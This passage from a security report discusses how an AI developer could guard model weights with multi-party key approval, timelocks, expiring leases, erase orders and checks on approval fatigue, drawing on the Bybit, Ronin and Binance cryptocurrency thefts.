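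The report cites TRM Labs figures showing that attacks on operational infrastructure took $2.2 billion in 2025, or 76% of the total stolen. The Bybit theft accounted for $1.46 billion of that. The other 44 incidents averaged about $17 million, still two and a half times the average for thefts that exploited a software bug. But the category also includes thefts using stolen keys, so these figures don't show how much thieves took through software pipelines alone.

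An AI developer has a similar pipeline for the machines that run its models. Programmers change the code, a build system turns it into a program, someone signs the program, and a deployment system installs it. The holders' devices accept any program whose fingerprint is on the approved list, so an intruder who can add a fingerprint can get the holders to send the key to a malicious program. Adding a program should therefore require the same quorum as releasing the key, and so should changing the list of machines, the outbound limit or the holders.

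Requiring key holders to approve code changes slows updates. Some companies change their software many times a day, and no group of key holders could review every change properly. The developer can keep the reviews manageable by putting only the code that must handle weights inside the enclave and leaving the website, billing and customer accounts outside. The enclave code might then change once a month while the rest changes freely. The enclave code would have to treat every request from outside as potentially malicious.

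The holders also need a reason to believe that a fingerprint matches the code they reviewed. Two build systems under separate control can compile the same code and compare the results. An intruder would have to take over both to insert malicious code without causing a mismatch.

The developer could also make every change to these rules wait 24 hours, during which any one holder can cancel it. Many cryptocurrency programs have such a delay, called a timelock. If Bybit's wallet had imposed one on changes to its own program, the company would have had a day to notice that a supposed payment was actually one of those changes. An urgent security fix can't always wait that long, so the developer might let the holders skip the delay if all five agree.

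### Approvals that outlast their purpose

If Ronin's old permission had expired after 30 days unless someone renewed it, it would have lapsed well before the attacker used it.

The permission Binance's attackers obtained had no expiry date either. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) describes EIP-7702 as a way for accounts to "persistently delegate" to a program. The permission stays in the account's ledger entry until the account's key signs a replacement.

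Tomlin mentions convenience as a reason for wanting such a permission, and Donnelly suggests another, which is avoiding attention. Binance 14 held 64 kinds of asset, so emptying it with ordinary payments would have taken 64 signatures, and each might have attracted attention. With the permission, the attackers took about $2.53 billion in a single transaction.

Binance took almost 3 hours 50 minutes to cancel the permission. The company had paused withdrawals by 22:35 UTC, but this stopped only its customers, because the attackers controlled their program from their own Ethereum account. Donnelly says Binance's own operations kept sending money to the wallet after the main theft. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether worth about $6.6 million, came more than 80 minutes after the news of the pause.

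Changing the key would not have cancelled the permission. An Ethereum account's address comes from its key, so a new key creates a new account and leaves the old one unchanged. Binance could move any remaining money to the new account, but anything that later arrived at the old address would still be at risk. Giving the holders new shares of the same key would not have changed the ledger.

Only the old key could sign the cancellation, and Binance's MPC system reportedly had no ready way to do this. Basis Desk, in an AI-generated summary of another outlet's report, says the engineers had to write a custom process. Writing that process during a theft and checking that it was safe probably took much longer than the cryptography. Urban reports that a prepared MPC system can complete a signature in microseconds, not counting the preparation.

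A custodian that shuts down a hijacked signing service may lose its usual way to sign cancellations. It should therefore have a separate way to cancel permissions and practise using it.

### Withdrawing weights from a running machine

A machine with the weights in memory no longer needs the key, so it has standing approval to use them. The developer can limit this approval in several ways, and an example with 5,000 servers that each hold a 1 TB model illustrates the drawbacks.

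The holders could approve each load of the weights, with approval ending when the machine restarts. Large systems restart often. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If a power failure restarted 5,000 servers, a holder who spent 30 seconds on each request would need almost 42 hours to approve them all. The holders could approve all the servers at once, but then one mistake would affect all of them. And if a machine runs for a month without restarting, its approval lasts a month.

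Under a **short lease**, the enclave program must renew its permission every hour or erase the weights. The holders can withdraw approval by not renewing it. For 5,000 servers this means 120,000 renewals a day, too many for people to handle but easy for computers. If each renewal were an MPC signature, the preparation would take less than three minutes of computing a day at the best rate Urban reports, 1.3 milliseconds per signature in batches of 10,000. That rate comes from a vendor's own test and leaves out the final signing step, but a real system could be many times slower and still keep up.

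A lease means that a fault in the renewal system can take down the whole service. If the system is down for more than an hour, every server erases its model. The servers then have to reload 5,000 TB in total, which takes nearly three hours if the storage system can send 500 GB per second. A five-minute lease would let the holders withdraw approval sooner, but a six-minute fault could then cause the same outage.

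The holders can also send a signed order to erase the weights. Each enclave program checks the signature and erases the weights within seconds. But an intruder who controls the server might block the order. A lease is safer against this because blocking messages also blocks the renewals it needs. Thiergart and colleagues mention that chips could erase sensitive data by themselves when they detect tampering. As a last resort, staff can cut the power, which soon clears the chips' memory.

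| Method | Time to withdraw approval | Cost with 5,000 servers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh approval at each load | Until the next restart | Up to 5,000 decisions per holder after a power failure | Does not affect a running machine |
| One-hour lease | At most an hour | 120,000 automatic renewals a day | A long fault erases every copy |
| Order to erase | Seconds | Nearly three hours to reload everything | An intruder may block the order |

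A developer would probably want both a lease and an erase order, with the lease as a backup in case the order doesn't arrive. Neither works if the intruder has broken the enclave and can stop the program from erasing anything, and neither affects a copy that has already left.

Erasing the weights may also destroy evidence of what the intruder did, so it is sometimes better to cut the machine's outbound connection first. That stops further copying over the network and leaves the memory intact for investigators.

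Stopping a machine should take fewer people than starting one. Thiergart and colleagues cite NIST's advice to consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when safety depends on an immediate response. A developer could let any one holder cut connections and block new key releases, but require two to erase every copy. A dishonest holder could then interrupt the service but could not use this power to get the weights.

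How fast withdrawal needs to be depends on how quickly data can leave:

data copied = outbound rate × (time to notice + time to withdraw).

With a limit of 100 GB a day, withdrawing approval as slowly as Binance did would let a thief copy about 16 GB. That is 1.6% of a 1 TB file, or 16% if the thief had first compressed the file tenfold. Without a limit, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy the whole uncompressed file in about 13 minutes, so even a one-hour lease would expire too late.

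Noticing the intruder quickly usually matters more than withdrawing approval quickly. A thief who went unnoticed for nine days, as Binance's attackers apparently did before they moved any coins, could send out 900 GB under the same limit. Cutting the time it takes to withdraw approval from four hours to a few seconds would keep only about 17 GB from leaving.

### When people approve by habit

People who receive too many requests start to approve them without checking. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor, who refused at first but eventually accepted one. Microsoft reported the same year that about 1% of users accept an unexpected request the first time. If each further request also had a 1% chance of being accepted, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of success.

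Medicine has more evidence. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding them was often correct because many were irrelevant, but clinicians who get used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may stop reading them and miss one that matters. In a three-week experiment that Anthony Vance and colleagues published in 2018, people heeded security warnings less and less over time, though the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing appearance.

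None of this research studied people who guard model weights or large wallets. A trained holder who sees two requests a week would probably do better than a busy doctor or a contractor whose phone keeps buzzing. The Bybit theft is not clear evidence of the same habit, even though it happened during what *ByBit largest heist in history spurs security reflections and challenges in laundering* (Mishcon de Reya, 2025) calls a routine transfer between wallets. Bybit's signers could not easily read the instruction on their devices, so more attention might not have prevented the theft.

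Habit is especially harmful to a quorum because it affects all the holders at once. If three holders each have an independent 90% chance of spotting a bad request, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If too many requests have reduced each holder's chance of spotting it to 20%, the chance that all three miss it rises to 51%.

Custodians already have to automate most approvals. Binance 14 alone had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions, according to Donnelly. An AI developer with 5,000 servers that each restart once a month would have about 167 restarts a day, or one every nine minutes, which is too many for people to examine properly.

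People should decide questions that need judgment and come up rarely, such as whether to approve a new program, open a new site or raise the outbound limit. Machines should enforce the resulting limits. For example, three people could approve one program on 5,000 listed servers for a week, with at most 300 key releases a day. Automated holders would then check each restart against those terms. If restarts after a power failure required more than 300 releases, the people would have to find out why before raising the limit.

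This weekly approval is a standing approval, but it has an expiry date and a maximum. It also means machines hold the shares used for restarts, so an intruder who took over three of them could ignore the limits. The developer has to keep those machines as independent of each other as it would keep people holding the shares.

The SL5 draft divides work similarly for data entering the protected network. Software screens everything, and people review what it flags or cannot process. If that is too much to review, they may check a sample large enough to show whether the screening works.

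The developer can also measure whether its holders are paying attention. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test the staff, and a developer could send its holders an occasional bad request, such as one with an unknown program or an expiry date a year away. The test request should not be able to release a real key. If the holders approve three out of ten test requests, they need fewer or clearer requests in their regular work before the developer adds more holders.
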